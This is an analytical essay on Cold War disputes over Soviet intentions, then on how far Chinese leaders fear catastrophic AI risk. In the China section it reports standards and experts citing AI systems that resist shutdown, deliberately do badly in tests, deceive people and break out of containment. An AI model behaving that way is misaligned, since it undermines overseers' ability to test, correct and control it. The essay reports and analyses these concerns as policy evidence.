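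Perroots's commander asked him whether American forces should raise their own readiness, and he advised against it. He did not learn until December that the alert had also covered the Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland and had included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known this in November.

The missile forces' actions are less clear. Viktor Yesin, who worked on medium-range missiles at their headquarters, recalled that they went on combat alert but never came close to launching. CIA and warning officials replied to Perroots that no Soviet strategic forces had adopted a posture like that of the air units. The State Department published their reply in an official history.

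### The board and its critics

Perroots's letter prompted an inquiry by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the body that had pressed for Team B in 1976. The board's report, which the National Security Archive (2015) obtained, concluded that Washington might unintentionally have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The board had little doubt that the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviets. It thought some of their forces had apparently been preparing to preempt or answer a NATO strike.

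The board criticized two intelligence estimates from 1984, which had stated firmly that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict. Fritz Ermarth, who wrote the first, later said that the Soviets had been "just rattling their pots and pans". The board objected that his estimate was firm despite admitting uncertainty about how Soviet leaders saw the United States and made decisions. It argued that Americans knew they would not start a war and had wrongly assumed that the Kremlin knew this too. Team B had also accused the agencies of mirror-imaging, in 1976, but it thought the error had made them see Soviet leaders as too peaceful, while the board thought it had made them underestimate Soviet fear.

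William Casey, Reagan's director of central intelligence, had a better argument for taking the fear seriously. In a memo published by the National Security Archive, he told Reagan that the Soviet military measures required sacrifices, which made Moscow's expressions of concern more believable. In spring 1984, for example, the army did not send its trucks to help with the harvest. A government that only wanted to frighten West European voters could have done so with speeches.

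The officials who answered Perroots suggested other motives. Andropov may have exaggerated the threat to win the generals' support for his rise to power, and some analysts thought Moscow wanted Washington to detect the measures and become more conciliatory. These motives would explain some alarms better than others. Perroots found that the Soviet air force had secretly stopped flights for a week, which Moscow would hardly have hidden if it wanted Washington to notice.

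The board interviewed more than 75 people, all of them American or British officials, so its report is better evidence of what Soviet aircraft did than of what the Politburo thought. The board also made mistakes or took shortcuts. In a reply on the blog Unredacted, a critic pointed out that it had claimed the exercise included live mobilisation. It based this claim on someone's account of American aircraft practising with dummy warheads on unspecified dates.

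### What Miles found in the East

Miles used East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet documents, along with memoirs and interviews. He found that Warsaw Pact officers knew the exercise's script in advance. An East German military report said that the rehearsal of nuclear escalation did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign that the alliance was preparing for war.

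The Politburo met on 15 and 24 November and discussed mainly domestic matters. Gorbachev, then a member, later said that the Politburo never discussed the exercise. The National Security Archive replies that Andropov was ill and governed from his hospital bed, where nobody took Politburo minutes. But his bodyguards recalled no emergency visits, and the Politburo had met without him the day after the airliner was shot down. It would presumably have met again if its members had expected a nuclear attack.

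Other parts of Miles's case are weaker. He writes that the Warsaw Pact ended its alert on 9 November, the day the exercise turned to nuclear use, and that no government fearing a disguised attack would have done so. Elsewhere he dates the nuclear phase from 7 November, and Perroots wrote that photographs did not show fully armed Soviet fighters on alert at an East German base until about 9 November. The alert may have ended that day, but the timing is too uncertain to show that Moscow was relaxed.

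He also argues that the story of a near-war depends, directly or indirectly, on Gordievsky. The claim that Moscow feared an attack under cover of the exercise does depend largely on him, but the evidence for the alert does not. The Americans discovered the alert by eavesdropping, and Gordievsky knew nothing about it. Miles doubts Gordievsky's report of an urgent KGB telegram on 8 or 9 November, partly because officers in the Washington embassy did not remember it. But according to a note in the official history, which the National Security Archive has posted, Moscow sent the telegram to stations in Western Europe. No copy has been found, so it is still unclear whether the telegram existed.

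Both sides have quoted selectively. Miles quotes Andropov's remark to Mielke without "Maybe I am wrong". He also quotes Yesin as saying that commanders knew NATO was not planning a nuclear strike, but omits Yesin's next words, that they "couldn't fully eliminate the chance" of one. He cites the memoirs of Anatolii Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, as saying that Soviet leaders never envisaged an American surprise attack like Pearl Harbor, but Dobrynin named Andropov as the "probable exception" among the general secretaries he served.

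In 2018 the National Security Archive published an article from *Military Thought* on the difficulty of telling NATO's exercises from preparations for an attack. The Soviet author attributed this observation to "Western military observers". The Archive suggested at the time that the attribution disguised a Soviet worry, which is possible. But when it quoted the passage again in 2025, it replaced the attribution with an ellipsis. This made the worry sound more like the General Staff's own, and readers could not judge whether it was.

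The two sides disagree less about November 1983 than their titles suggest. The National Security Archive concedes that there is no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch, and Miles accepts that some Soviet units raised their readiness. They disagree about whether senior leaders thought the exercise might hide an attack. Ustinov wrote in Pravda on 19 November that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from a real deployment, but he was also campaigning against the new missiles. Miles is probably right that the leaders did not expect an attack that week. He is less convincing when he writes that it was normal to mobilise in response to a large exercise, since the American report on the 4th Air Army mentioned preparations to use nuclear weapons immediately.

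### Records released and withdrawn

The State Department printed Perroots's letter in February 2021, in a 15-page appendix to its official history. Its historians wrote that the Soviet military had "unquestionably" reacted differently to this exercise than to earlier ones, but that the reason remained unclear. The National Security Archive then sued for the original letter and lost, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2024. The State Department later took down the volume and reissued it without the appendix, citing the lawsuit, though neither court had ordered it to remove anything. *State Department Erases 15 Pages of Nuclear History*, published by Reader Supported News and written by someone who had spent more than a decade at the Archive, dates the reissue to January 2025.

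In November 2025 the National Security Archive republished the missing pages and added a CIA report on how Warsaw Pact officers expected a nuclear war to begin. The Archive presented the collection as evidence of genuine fear among Soviet commanders. The CIA's analysts, however, wrote that they did not know how far the war scare reflected "a real fear of imminent nuclear war" and how far Soviet officials had created or used it for their own ends. In July 2026 the Archive's *Able Archer 83 Project Postings* listed nothing newer than the November 2025 collection.

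### Caution and preemption

Even if Miles is right about that November, Soviet leaders feared the years ahead. He describes their worry that accurate American missiles, combined with Reagan's planned missile defences, would one day let Washington strike without suffering retaliation. In a January 1984 memorandum cited by the State Department, Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on Reagan's National Security Council staff, wrote that Soviet leaders were not overly nervous about an immediate clash but were very nervous about the military balance in five to ten years. Leaders who trusted their shelters and missiles to get them through a war would have had less reason to worry. Team B had expected the Soviet threat to peak between 1980 and 1983, but the KGB's main task in those years was to watch for an American attack.

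The leaders also acted cautiously when they had time to think. On 24 November the Politburo decided not to shoot down the next foreign aircraft that strayed into Soviet airspace. The General Staff had been cautious on 26 September, when it had only minutes to decide. A satellite system wrongly reported American missiles in flight, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed the warning. His superiors accepted his judgement at once, which they would have been less likely to do if they had been expecting an attack.

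But in the same year, Soviet forces rehearsed a preemptive strike in the exercise Zapad-83, according to General Valentin Varennikov, who served on the General Staff. In memoirs quoted by the National Security Archive, he recalled that the strike was to be launched if they received "reliable data" that the enemy had decided to attack. The CIA report released in 2025 found that the Pershing II gave Soviet commanders a further incentive to strike first if they judged NATO's use of nuclear weapons imminent. Under such plans, a mistaken report from a trusted source could have started a war that the leaders dreaded.

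## Who read Moscow correctly

Team B, the intelligence agencies and Garthoff were each right about some Soviet beliefs and wrong about others. The table covers six claims from the dispute separately. Team B's positions come from the U.S. Department of State's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (1976) and from quotations in Garthoff, who also traces the agencies' estimates.

| Claim about Soviet leaders | Team B | The estimates | Garthoff | Later evidence | How firm |
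|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They expected to win a nuclear war | They seemed to have concluded that they could | The agencies split in 1976 and again in 1980 | No evidence that they ever believed it | Mostly against | Fairly firm for the top leaders, weaker for their officers |
| They sought superiority | Yes, "the maximum possible measure" | From 1973: a lead, if they could get one | No evidence that they thought a war-winning lead attainable | For, but as a source of security and influence | Fairly firm on the aim, less so on the purpose |
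| They rejected MAD as a desirable state | Yes, and all "its corollaries" too | Yes, but they accepted mutual deterrence as a fact (1977) | Team B's version was "demonstrably untrue" | Supports the 1977 estimate | Firm |
| They would preempt | Yes, if war appeared imminent | In 1989, did not rule out an attack to forestall NATO | Ridiculed the same passage for also suggesting an opportunistic attack | For in Europe, disputed for intercontinental missiles | Firm for Europe only |
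| They would take greater risks as the balance improved | Yes, perhaps including direct challenges to the West | Some probing; the military services expected more | They did not think the balance had freed their hands | Against direct challenges, unclear for poorer countries | Moderate |
| They would deploy far more warheads | Yes, in a build-up that nothing would moderate | Yes; forecasts from 1978 to 1985 were all too high | Both exaggerated | Against | Firm |

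### Superiority, vulnerability and preemption

Team B's view that Moscow sought strategic superiority holds up well. Former officials told the BDM interviewers that their leaders had tried to get ahead after reaching parity. Garthoff finds no evidence that the leaders thought superiority attainable, but by superiority he means a lead large enough to survive and win a nuclear war. A government can want a smaller lead, and the 1974 estimate recognised this. It considered whether Moscow wanted "some form of militarily or politically useful strategic superiority", and doubted that Moscow had firmly chosen either parity or a clear lead. The officials' testimony suggests that Moscow was more decided than the estimate judged.

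On mutual assured destruction, Team B was right that Soviet leaders did not want their country to stay vulnerable, but it exaggerated the point. It wrote that stability, sufficiency and parity played no "noticeable role in Soviet military thinking", although Soviet officers had endorsed mutual deterrence in their own restricted journal. The January 1977 estimate avoided this mistake.

The panel's claim that Soviet leaders would strike first if war looked imminent agrees with the Warsaw Pact's plans for Europe. The witnesses disagree about whether Moscow had, by 1980, given up the idea of striking first with intercontinental missiles. In February 1989 the agencies wrote, without referring specifically to nuclear weapons, that they could not rule out a Pact attack on NATO, either to seize an opportunity or to forestall a NATO success. Garthoff considers this one of the most bizarre estimates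 of the Cold War because it raised the possibility of an opportunistic attack several years into Gorbachev's rule. The worry about an attack to forestall a NATO success was less bizarre, since Pact officers had rehearsed one for years.

### Victory and risk

The evidence is against Team B's best-known claim, that Soviet leaders thought they could win. CIA analysts of the Soviet Union rejected it in June 1988, concluding that the leadership "has come to believe" that it could not win an all-out nuclear war in any meaningful way, even by striking first. Calculations using Soviet methods of assessing damage showed that the American ability to retaliate had grown during the 1970s, despite the new Soviet missiles, and could nearly double again by the end of the 1980s. A Soviet planner making the same calculations would have found victory becoming less likely in the years when Team B thought Moscow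 might consider it achievable.

The phrase "has come to believe" leaves open whether the leaders had once thought otherwise. The February 1989 estimate found no sign that they had "ever been sanguine about the consequences" of a nuclear war. But a leader can dread the consequences and still expect to win, so this did not quite answer whether they had ever thought victory possible. The evidence for Brezhnev's first years in power is thin, consisting mainly of Mozzhorin's 1968 study, which Brezhnev may never have seen.

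Team B's prediction about risk-taking has fared worse than its account of doctrine. Its examples of growing boldness were Soviet support for one side in Angola's civil war and Brezhnev's October 1973 letter to Richard Nixon, which threatened to intervene alone in the Middle East to enforce a ceasefire. But Brezhnev sent the letter without the nuclear advantage that Team B thought would make Soviet leaders bolder. The Soviet Union had not yet deployed missiles with several independently aimed warheads, and it was falling further behind the United States in total warheads.

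The panel had warned of direct challenges to the West within ten years. When that period ended in 1986, Gorbachev was in power and urging disarmament. Garthoff remarks that Washington had needed a more imaginative "Team C". Andropov was already warning the KGB about a nuclear attack in March 1981, before any of Reagan's new missiles had entered service, which weakens the possible defense that American rearmament had changed Soviet minds in the meantime.

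Three months before Andropov's warning, the agencies were so divided that they issued an estimate with two complete sets of conclusions. Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of central intelligence, called the link between the strategic balance and Soviet behaviour uncertain. He expected Moscow to probe, but thought it "highly unlikely" to attack Western Europe or the United States. The military intelligence chiefs wrote that Soviet leaders were "now confident" that the balance had shifted their way, and predicted that they would become more aggressive. Andropov's orders are hard to reconcile with that confidence.

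The invasion of Afghanistan is better evidence for the hawks. But Moscow had invaded Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, when its nuclear forces were much weaker, so it may not have needed a better nuclear balance to invade a neighbour.

The State Department's intelligence bureau came closest to reading Moscow correctly, in its dissent of December 1976. It argued that Soviet leaders did not see a war-winning posture as practical and that their new weapons were an effort not to fall behind American technology. It also doubted that they expected to gain enough over the next ten years to change their behaviour much. The bureau underrated their wish to get ahead, but it recognised the fear of falling behind that Soviet witnesses later described.

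### The warheads that never came

From 1978 to 1985, the Soviet Union deployed fewer warheads than even the agencies' lowest forecasts. The Soviets came closest to the American total in 1990, when they had 10,700 strategic warheads and the United States had 12,700. The agencies also overestimated the pace of Soviet modernisation every year from 1974 to 1986. Of 17 new or improved systems, they overestimated initial deployment for ten and underestimated it for only one.

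CIA analysts noticed the problem in 1982. Each forecast looked reasonable by itself, but together they would have required a huge and unlikely increase in spending. Suppose a government has ten weapons programmes, each with a 70 percent chance of going ahead on schedule. An analyst who considers them one at a time will predict that all ten go ahead, but the best forecast for the total is seven. If the programmes are independent, the chance that all ten go ahead is about 3 percent, and competition for the same budget would make it smaller.

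The analysts could not tell which programmes Moscow would drop. By 1986 they could run thousands of simulations to allow for this uncertainty, but Douglas MacEachin, who headed the CIA's Soviet analysis, failed to get even a footnote about the problem into that year's estimate.

Team B had been more emphatic, writing that the needs of the civilian economy were unlikely to restrain Soviet strategic forces in the foreseeable future. In 1982 the CIA found that Soviet military spending had grown by about 2 percent a year since 1976, not the 4 to 5 percent it had estimated, and that spending on new weapons had hardly grown at all. Soviet leaders had slowed the growth of military spending at about the time Team B was writing.

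### Verdicts on Team B

Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the estimates proved wrong. The panel expected the Soviets to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but they had 235. It thought the agencies were too relaxed about the SS-16 mobile missile (Temp-2S in Soviet usage), which Garthoff says never entered service. It also predicted a mobile defence against missiles that the Soviets never fielded. The panel wrote that it would be "difficult to overestimate" the scale of Soviet research on particle beams for shooting down warheads, but Garthoff says it did overestimate it.

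Most of his list concerns weapons, whereas the panel's main complaint was about method. Steven Rosen, a Harvard professor who commented on Garthoff's chapter, defended the exercise on those grounds. He thought it had forced analysts to see that Soviet leaders held different views about nuclear weapons and believed that more was better. But Rosen's own example of mirror-imaging is awkward for Team B, because the error made the danger to America look larger. He said that analysts had assumed Moscow mainly wanted to strike the United States, and so had predicted too many intercontinental weapons and too few medium-range ones.

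Garthoff's explanation of the low missile forecasts of the 1960s also complicates the panel's diagnosis. The estimators thought a few hundred protected missiles would be enough for Soviet deterrence. He points out that the United States also wanted mainly to deter, yet had chosen to build more than 1,000. The estimators had expected Soviet leaders to follow American theory more closely than American leaders did, and would have done better to use what the United States had built as their guide. The same comparison weakens the claim that the later Soviet build-up was unprecedented. The Soviet Union added 1,050 missile launchers and bombers from 1968 to 1972, and the United States had added 1,060 in the previous five years.

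Anne Cahn treats the exercise as a political attack in her history, *Killing Detente: The Right Attacks the CIA* (1998), which Garthoff recommends. Several of the panel's members were certainly campaigning against détente, but their motives do not show whether they were right about the Soviet Union.

Pipes (1986), in *Team B*, made the same point in the panel's defence. He wrote that nobody would accuse a doctor who diagnosed a fatal illness of wishing the patient harm. He complained that critics had asked why Team B said Moscow was seeking superiority, but never whether it was. He had a case that Moscow was, but he also argued that the size and accuracy of the new Soviet missiles "could have no other conceivable mission" than destroying America's deterrent. The accuracy figures in Kataev's papers have badly weakened that argument.

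Howard Stoertz, who had been in charge of the official estimate in 1976, replied in a letter to Commentary. He gave the outside panels some credit for the agencies' growing attention to Soviet doctrine, but thought that Soviet behaviour since 1977 cast doubt on the claim that Moscow believed it could win. Pipes answered that boasts of victory had become less common largely because the publicity about Team B had shown Soviet leaders how much harm the boasts did abroad. As evidence, he wrote that Brezhnev first called nuclear war unwinnable in January 1977, just after the story broke. But at Tula that month, Brezhnev denied seeking superiority and did not say whether anyone could win. Pipes thus treated both the boasts and their disappearance as proof that Soviet leaders believed in victory, since he took the disappearance to mean they were hiding that belief.

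The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence research group, still commended Team B in March 2025, when its journal reprinted parts of the panel's report from the U.S. Department of State edition. In a short preface, the institute credited Team B with exposing mirror-imaging and the habit of judging each Soviet weapons programme in isolation, and warned that such errors persist. It did not compare the panel's forecasts with what the Soviets later built. Team B was right that the agencies judged programmes separately. It thought this habit hid the full size of the build-up, but over the next ten years the habit made the agencies' forecasts too high.

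### Why Moscow distrusted the balance

In *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017), Brendan Green and Austin Long argued instead that Soviet leaders doubted mutual assured destruction would last, because they feared American counterforce weapons might take away their ability to retaliate. Green examined American policy in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), which Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues debated with him in *Roundtable XXIII-11* (2021).

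Green argues against the theory that nuclear weapons had made further military competition pointless. Robert Jervis, a leading proponent of the theory, wrote that "MAD is a fact, not a policy". According to the theory, once both sides could retaliate after any attack, neither could escape its vulnerability, and neither needed to match the other's new weapons. Green thinks the balance was more delicate. Better guidance or submarine tracking could make a government unsure whether it would still be able to retaliate in ten years, so it had to keep investing just to stay safe.

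He found good reasons for Soviet leaders to worry. A former senior American intelligence official told him and Long that in the 1970s the United States could have destroyed every Soviet missile submarine at sea on a signal. On 16 November 1976, as Team B was finishing its report, two State Department officials wrote to Henry Kissinger about the planned MX missile. They estimated that with the MX in service, an American first strike in the mid-1980s could destroy nearly 90 percent of Soviet strategic warheads.

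At least one Soviet insider had seen the danger of a preemptive strike. Pipes quotes a 1975 book by Andrei Sakharov, a creator of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, who warned that missiles with multiple warheads would make such a strike advantageous and "relatively safe, for either side". Pipes used this as a warning about Moscow, but by Sakharov's logic Soviet leaders had just as much reason to fear Washington.

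If Green and Long are right, the hawks described Soviet doctrine fairly well. Moscow did not trust mutual vulnerability, wanted weapons that could limit damage to the Soviet Union, and had reasons to fire early. But the hawks attributed these policies to confidence, while Green and Long attribute them to fear.

Charles Glaser, who helped develop the theory that Green attacks, accepts that some Soviet doubt about the future was probably justified. But he notes that Soviet land-based missiles were still highly survivable when the submarines were most vulnerable, so Moscow seems never to have lost its ability to retaliate. Green agrees that the stalemate lasted throughout the Cold War. The Soviet Union had 6,000 warheads in 1980, so 600 would have remained even if only a tenth had survived an attack.

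Glaser also doubts that worries about the future would affect a decision to start a crisis today. Green replies that a government surprised by its rival's progress may become cautious at once, because it wonders what else it has missed. His example is Soviet behaviour during the war scare of the early 1980s.

The Soviet side of this argument rests on less evidence than the American side. American work on finding submarines was among Washington's best-kept secrets, and it could frighten Moscow only if Moscow learned of it. Soviet planners gave more direct evidence of fear when they told the BDM interviewers about the growing power of the American arsenal. Two other reviewers, Vipin Narang and Fiona Cunningham, asked whether the Soviets shared the American wish to escape vulnerability or were only reacting to it. Green suspects that Washington was keener, but that Moscow was "not uninterested",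 partly because Soviet civilians had weak control over their generals. He thinks a full answer must wait until more Russian archives open.

### Missiles, speeches and meetings

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Jervis distinguished two kinds of evidence that governments use to judge one another. A government can send signals, such as speeches, whether or not it means them. Indices are evidence that observers trust because they think it is hard to fake. American hawks treated missiles and shelters as indices of Soviet aims, though these were better indices of Soviet capabilities.

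In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis argued that people tend to fit new evidence to what they already believe and to miss how threatening their own side looks to others. Glaser gives the example of the officials in Green's book, who were alarmed that the Soviets were pursuing counterforce and rejecting American ideas of stability. He says much of their criticism applied better to the United States, which was leading the counterforce competition.

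In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo compared how leaders and intelligence agencies judged adversaries, using British views of Nazi Germany and American views of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan administrations. She found that leaders relied heavily on their existing beliefs and on vivid personal impressions, including those from meetings with the other side's leaders. Intelligence agencies concentrated on the adversary's military forces.

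Garthoff's account of the agencies supports her. He writes that they devoted virtually all of their collection and analysis to estimating Soviet capabilities. Satellites could photograph silos, and each military service knew most about the Soviet forces that resembled its own. The services also had budgets at stake, because planners used the estimates when deciding which American weapons to buy. Richard Betts, a Columbia professor who commented on Garthoff's chapter, thought the agencies should have focused on how the Soviets would fight rather than why they were arming. MacEachin likewise called the attempt to judge intentions a trap.

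Concentrating on weapons made the agencies slow to notice a change in Soviet intentions. By the middle of 1988, Reagan had met Gorbachev four times and had said in Moscow that he no longer thought of the Soviet Union as an evil empire. Soviet military spending was still growing by about 3 percent a year under an existing five-year plan, so weapons counts gave little sign of a new policy. In June, CIA analysts who had followed the debates among Soviet officers and civilians reported a good chance that Gorbachev would make unilateral cuts by the end of the decade. But on 1 December, the agencies said in a joint estimate that they had found "no convincing evidence" of basic changes in the Soviet approach to fighting a nuclear war. Less than a week later, Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe.

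## The ambiguous record on Beijing and catastrophic AI risk

Western analysts disagree about whether China's leaders fear catastrophic AI risk, meaning mass harm from the misuse of advanced AI or the loss of human control over it. Like the Americans who argued over Brezhnev's speeches, they draw opposite conclusions from a few official statements and acts.

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* is the most hopeful collection of this material. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to agree to halt the development of superhuman AI, published it in July 2026 and expanded it in October. MIRI's proposal needs China to be willing, and the memo includes no evidence that it isn't. But several of the people quoted in the memo are very senior. The table lists three of the memo's examples and the founding of China's AI safety association,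 which the memo also cites.

| Text or act | Who was behind it | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| Speech at Davos, January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier | Foreign politicians and executives |
| Founding of the China AI Safety and Development Association, February 2025 | Academics and state research bodies, apparently with government support | Foreign officials and AI safety institutes |
| Speech in Shanghai, July 2026 | Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary | Foreign delegations and the AI industry |
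| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | A state committee that sets cybersecurity and AI standards | Probably Chinese companies and regulators |

### Ding at Davos and Xi in Shanghai

Ding told the World Economic Forum that "reckless competition among countries" over AI would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. He offered to help draw up rules under the United Nations so that AI would not become a "Pandora's Box".

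On the hopeful reading, a senior leader had called the race itself the danger, which a government that wanted only to win had little need to do. A sceptic would answer that the United States was ahead and was restricting China's access to advanced chips, so China stood to gain from any slowdown. Ding also proposed writing the rules at the United Nations, where Beijing has traditionally preferred to negotiate. Sincere fear and self-interest explain the speech about equally well. Like Brezhnev's declarations, it was easy to make whether or not he meant it, so it should change an analyst's mind only a little.

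Xi's speech matters more because he leads the Party and Chinese officials follow his positions. Opening the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, he said AI was advancing at "a staggering speed" and called for measures "to forestall loss of control". He also wanted laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control".

In July MIRI introduced this passage by saying Xi had warned that AI "could escape human control". In October it removed those words and kept the quotation. The correction was sensible, because Xi mentioned abuse and malicious use in the same passage, and a leader can worry about losing control over who uses a technology without imagining a machine that resists its operators. Still, "always under human control" is an odd phrase for someone thinking only about criminals or dissidents.

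A year earlier, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, advised readers to watch how seriously top leaders at the July 2025 Shanghai conference engaged with the safety of the most advanced AI, and whether concrete commitments followed. That year Premier Li Qiang called for a global governance framework "as soon as possible". In 2026 Xi attended the conference himself and spoke of losing control of AI. That is progress on engagement, but the passages MIRI quotes contain nothing that would cost a Chinese developer money or delay its work.

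### What "safety" means in Chinese standards

The September 2026 framework is the most specific of the four. In the passages MIRI quotes, the standards committee, TC260, saw a trend towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to make better AI systems. It wrote that whether the technology "may exceed human anticipation and control demands attention and vigilance". It listed disobedience and deception among the risks of AI models, and mentioned industry reports of systems that had resisted shutdown, deliberately done badly in tests or broken out of the environments meant to contain them.

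Western researchers who fear a loss of control worry about these same things. The committee went into more detail than it would have needed just to please foreigners, and its framework's most likely users are Chinese. The framework is therefore better evidence than Ding's speech that Chinese specialists, at least, are concerned. But its drafters may have been summarising foreign research, as conscientious standards writers would whether or not it alarmed them. They also asked "whether" AI might escape control and did not predict that it would. Their views also don't show what Xi or the rest of the Politburo thinks.

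Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, warned in 2025 against assuming that Chinese officials and Western researchers mean the same thing by "AI safety". The Chinese term, *anquan*, means both safety and security. Colville examined standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had released that March. They required developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions, updated monthly, to guard against 31 kinds of risk. Violations of "core socialist values" were listed first. One set of sample questions, which a body central to drafting the standards helped write, treated advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

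Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two recommended none and praised the government's efforts to protect minority traditions. The third named some programmes but also praised the government.

Colville was arguing partly against Scott Singer, one of the Carnegie authors. Singer took an AI safety pledge signed by 17 Chinese companies in December 2024 as evidence of "strong similarity" between Chinese and foreign thinking about safeguards against catastrophe. Colville pointed out that ten of the 17 had contributed to the regulator's standards. He concluded that they probably understood "safety" largely as the Party did, with political security first.

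Colville showed that censorship is a large part of what Chinese officials enforce in the name of safety, but not that it is all they mean by the word. A chatbot that avoids questions about Uyghurs is evidence that the censorship rules work, but we can't infer from it whether the officials who wrote them also fear a model that deceives its testers. Matt Sheehan, another Carnegie researcher, argued that the official term had begun to include foreign concerns about existential risk. Both men could be right, since a term can acquire a new meaning while officials still care most about the old one. Framework 3.0, which TC260 issued more than a year after Colville wrote, supports Sheehan's argument because it contains a passage about machines resisting shutdown, which is hard to read as a disguised rule about political speech.

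His evidence is stronger on officials' priorities. A company cannot legally launch a model in China until it registers the model with the regulator and meets the regulator's standards. Developers therefore have to take political tests seriously, whether or not they worry about losing control of their models.

### A safety institute for foreign meetings

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted in February 2025 on the sidelines of an international AI summit in Paris. Its organisers presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had founded. Singer and his co-authors studied it through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents.

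They found that the leading experts "appear genuinely concerned" about catastrophe. These include Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet, the State Council, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In 2025 Yao warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". A small group of Chinese scientists began to worry about AI safety in the late 2010s, when the subject offered them little diplomatic advantage, which makes their concern easier to believe.

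The government's motives look different. Singer and colleagues thought that its backing for the association "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation". Other countries' institutes had begun to meet and work together, and China needed someone to send. The association suited this role. It was a network of existing bodies, with a phone number and address at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and it showed few signs of taking on work at home. The British and American institutes tested advanced models. The association did not, though some of its members did. They checked, for example, whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals, but the quality of this work was sometimes unclear. The Carnegie authors suspected that one member, an industrial development body with little connection to AI, might be there to balance the safety experts.

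Founding the association therefore required little of Beijing, which did not have to create a new regulator or impose new duties on its companies. But the authors thought a recent speech by Xi suggested that the experts might be influencing him. They also thought official support showed that he and his colleagues saw some value in having such people nearby.

MIRI's memo lists statements by Chinese experts and the Chinese state together, which makes it easy to miss the difference between them. In the statements it quotes, only scholars use the words "extinction" and "existential". Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. China's ambassador, briefing the Council that year, compared AI to a "runaway wild horse" and wanted people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The ambassador spoke for his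 government, and Yi's more alarming words do not show that the government shared Yi's view.

### The case that Beijing is simply racing

A sceptic can make a strong case that Beijing is simply racing, without accusing any Chinese official of lying, by pointing to what the government does when safety would be expensive. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, its chief executive met both Li Qiang and Xi, and the leadership pressed for faster adoption of AI and self-sufficiency in its underlying technology. The Carnegie paper of June 2025 said Beijing was taking part in international discussions without imposing binding safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. The emphasis on growth continued in December 2026, when an official at China's industry ministry valued the country's AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $180 billion)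 and promised further support for breakthroughs in chips and algorithms, according to Milliyet's *Çin'in yapay zeka endüstrisinin büyüklüğü 180 milyar doları aştı* (2026).

Beijing also cannot easily claim that it lacks the means to regulate. The standards Colville described show that it can make AI companies run thousands of tests before a launch when it cares about the result. If it feared catastrophe as much as dissent, it would probably make tests for catastrophic risks compulsory too.

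The armed forces also have reasons to hurry. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, argues in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. On this account, official warnings help Beijing by winning goodwill abroad and perhaps encouraging others to slow down, while Chinese companies carry on.

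Beijing may have tightened its binding rules since the Carnegie finding of mid-2025. The lack of a compulsory test may also partly reflect the difficulty of designing one, since it is harder to check whether a future model might escape control than whether a chatbot criticises the Party.

More importantly, a government can race to build something it fears. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese leaders think there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race and an 8 percent chance if only the Americans do. Stopping alone would reduce the danger by two percentage points and leave the technology to their main rival. They might well keep going, but they would also have good reason to want an agreement that bound both sides. Private companies behave in a similar way. Meta is developing advanced AI, yet in November 2026 its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it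 was "hard to imagine" humanity staying in control of a vastly superior intelligence.

The case for racing is therefore persuasive about Beijing's priorities, but it contains much less evidence about whether Chinese leaders think AI could end in disaster.

### The dialogue of September 2026

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade talks in the United States. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesman said it took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments formalized the dialogue later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington.

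The White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026". China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and put the next exchange "in November 2026". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com article, quotes both statements and explains that Donald Trump dislikes the term AI and prefers "super intelligence". The American name therefore does not mean that Washington planned to discuss machines more capable than people, or that Beijing refused to. The two statements are otherwise almost the same. Both provide for an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents.

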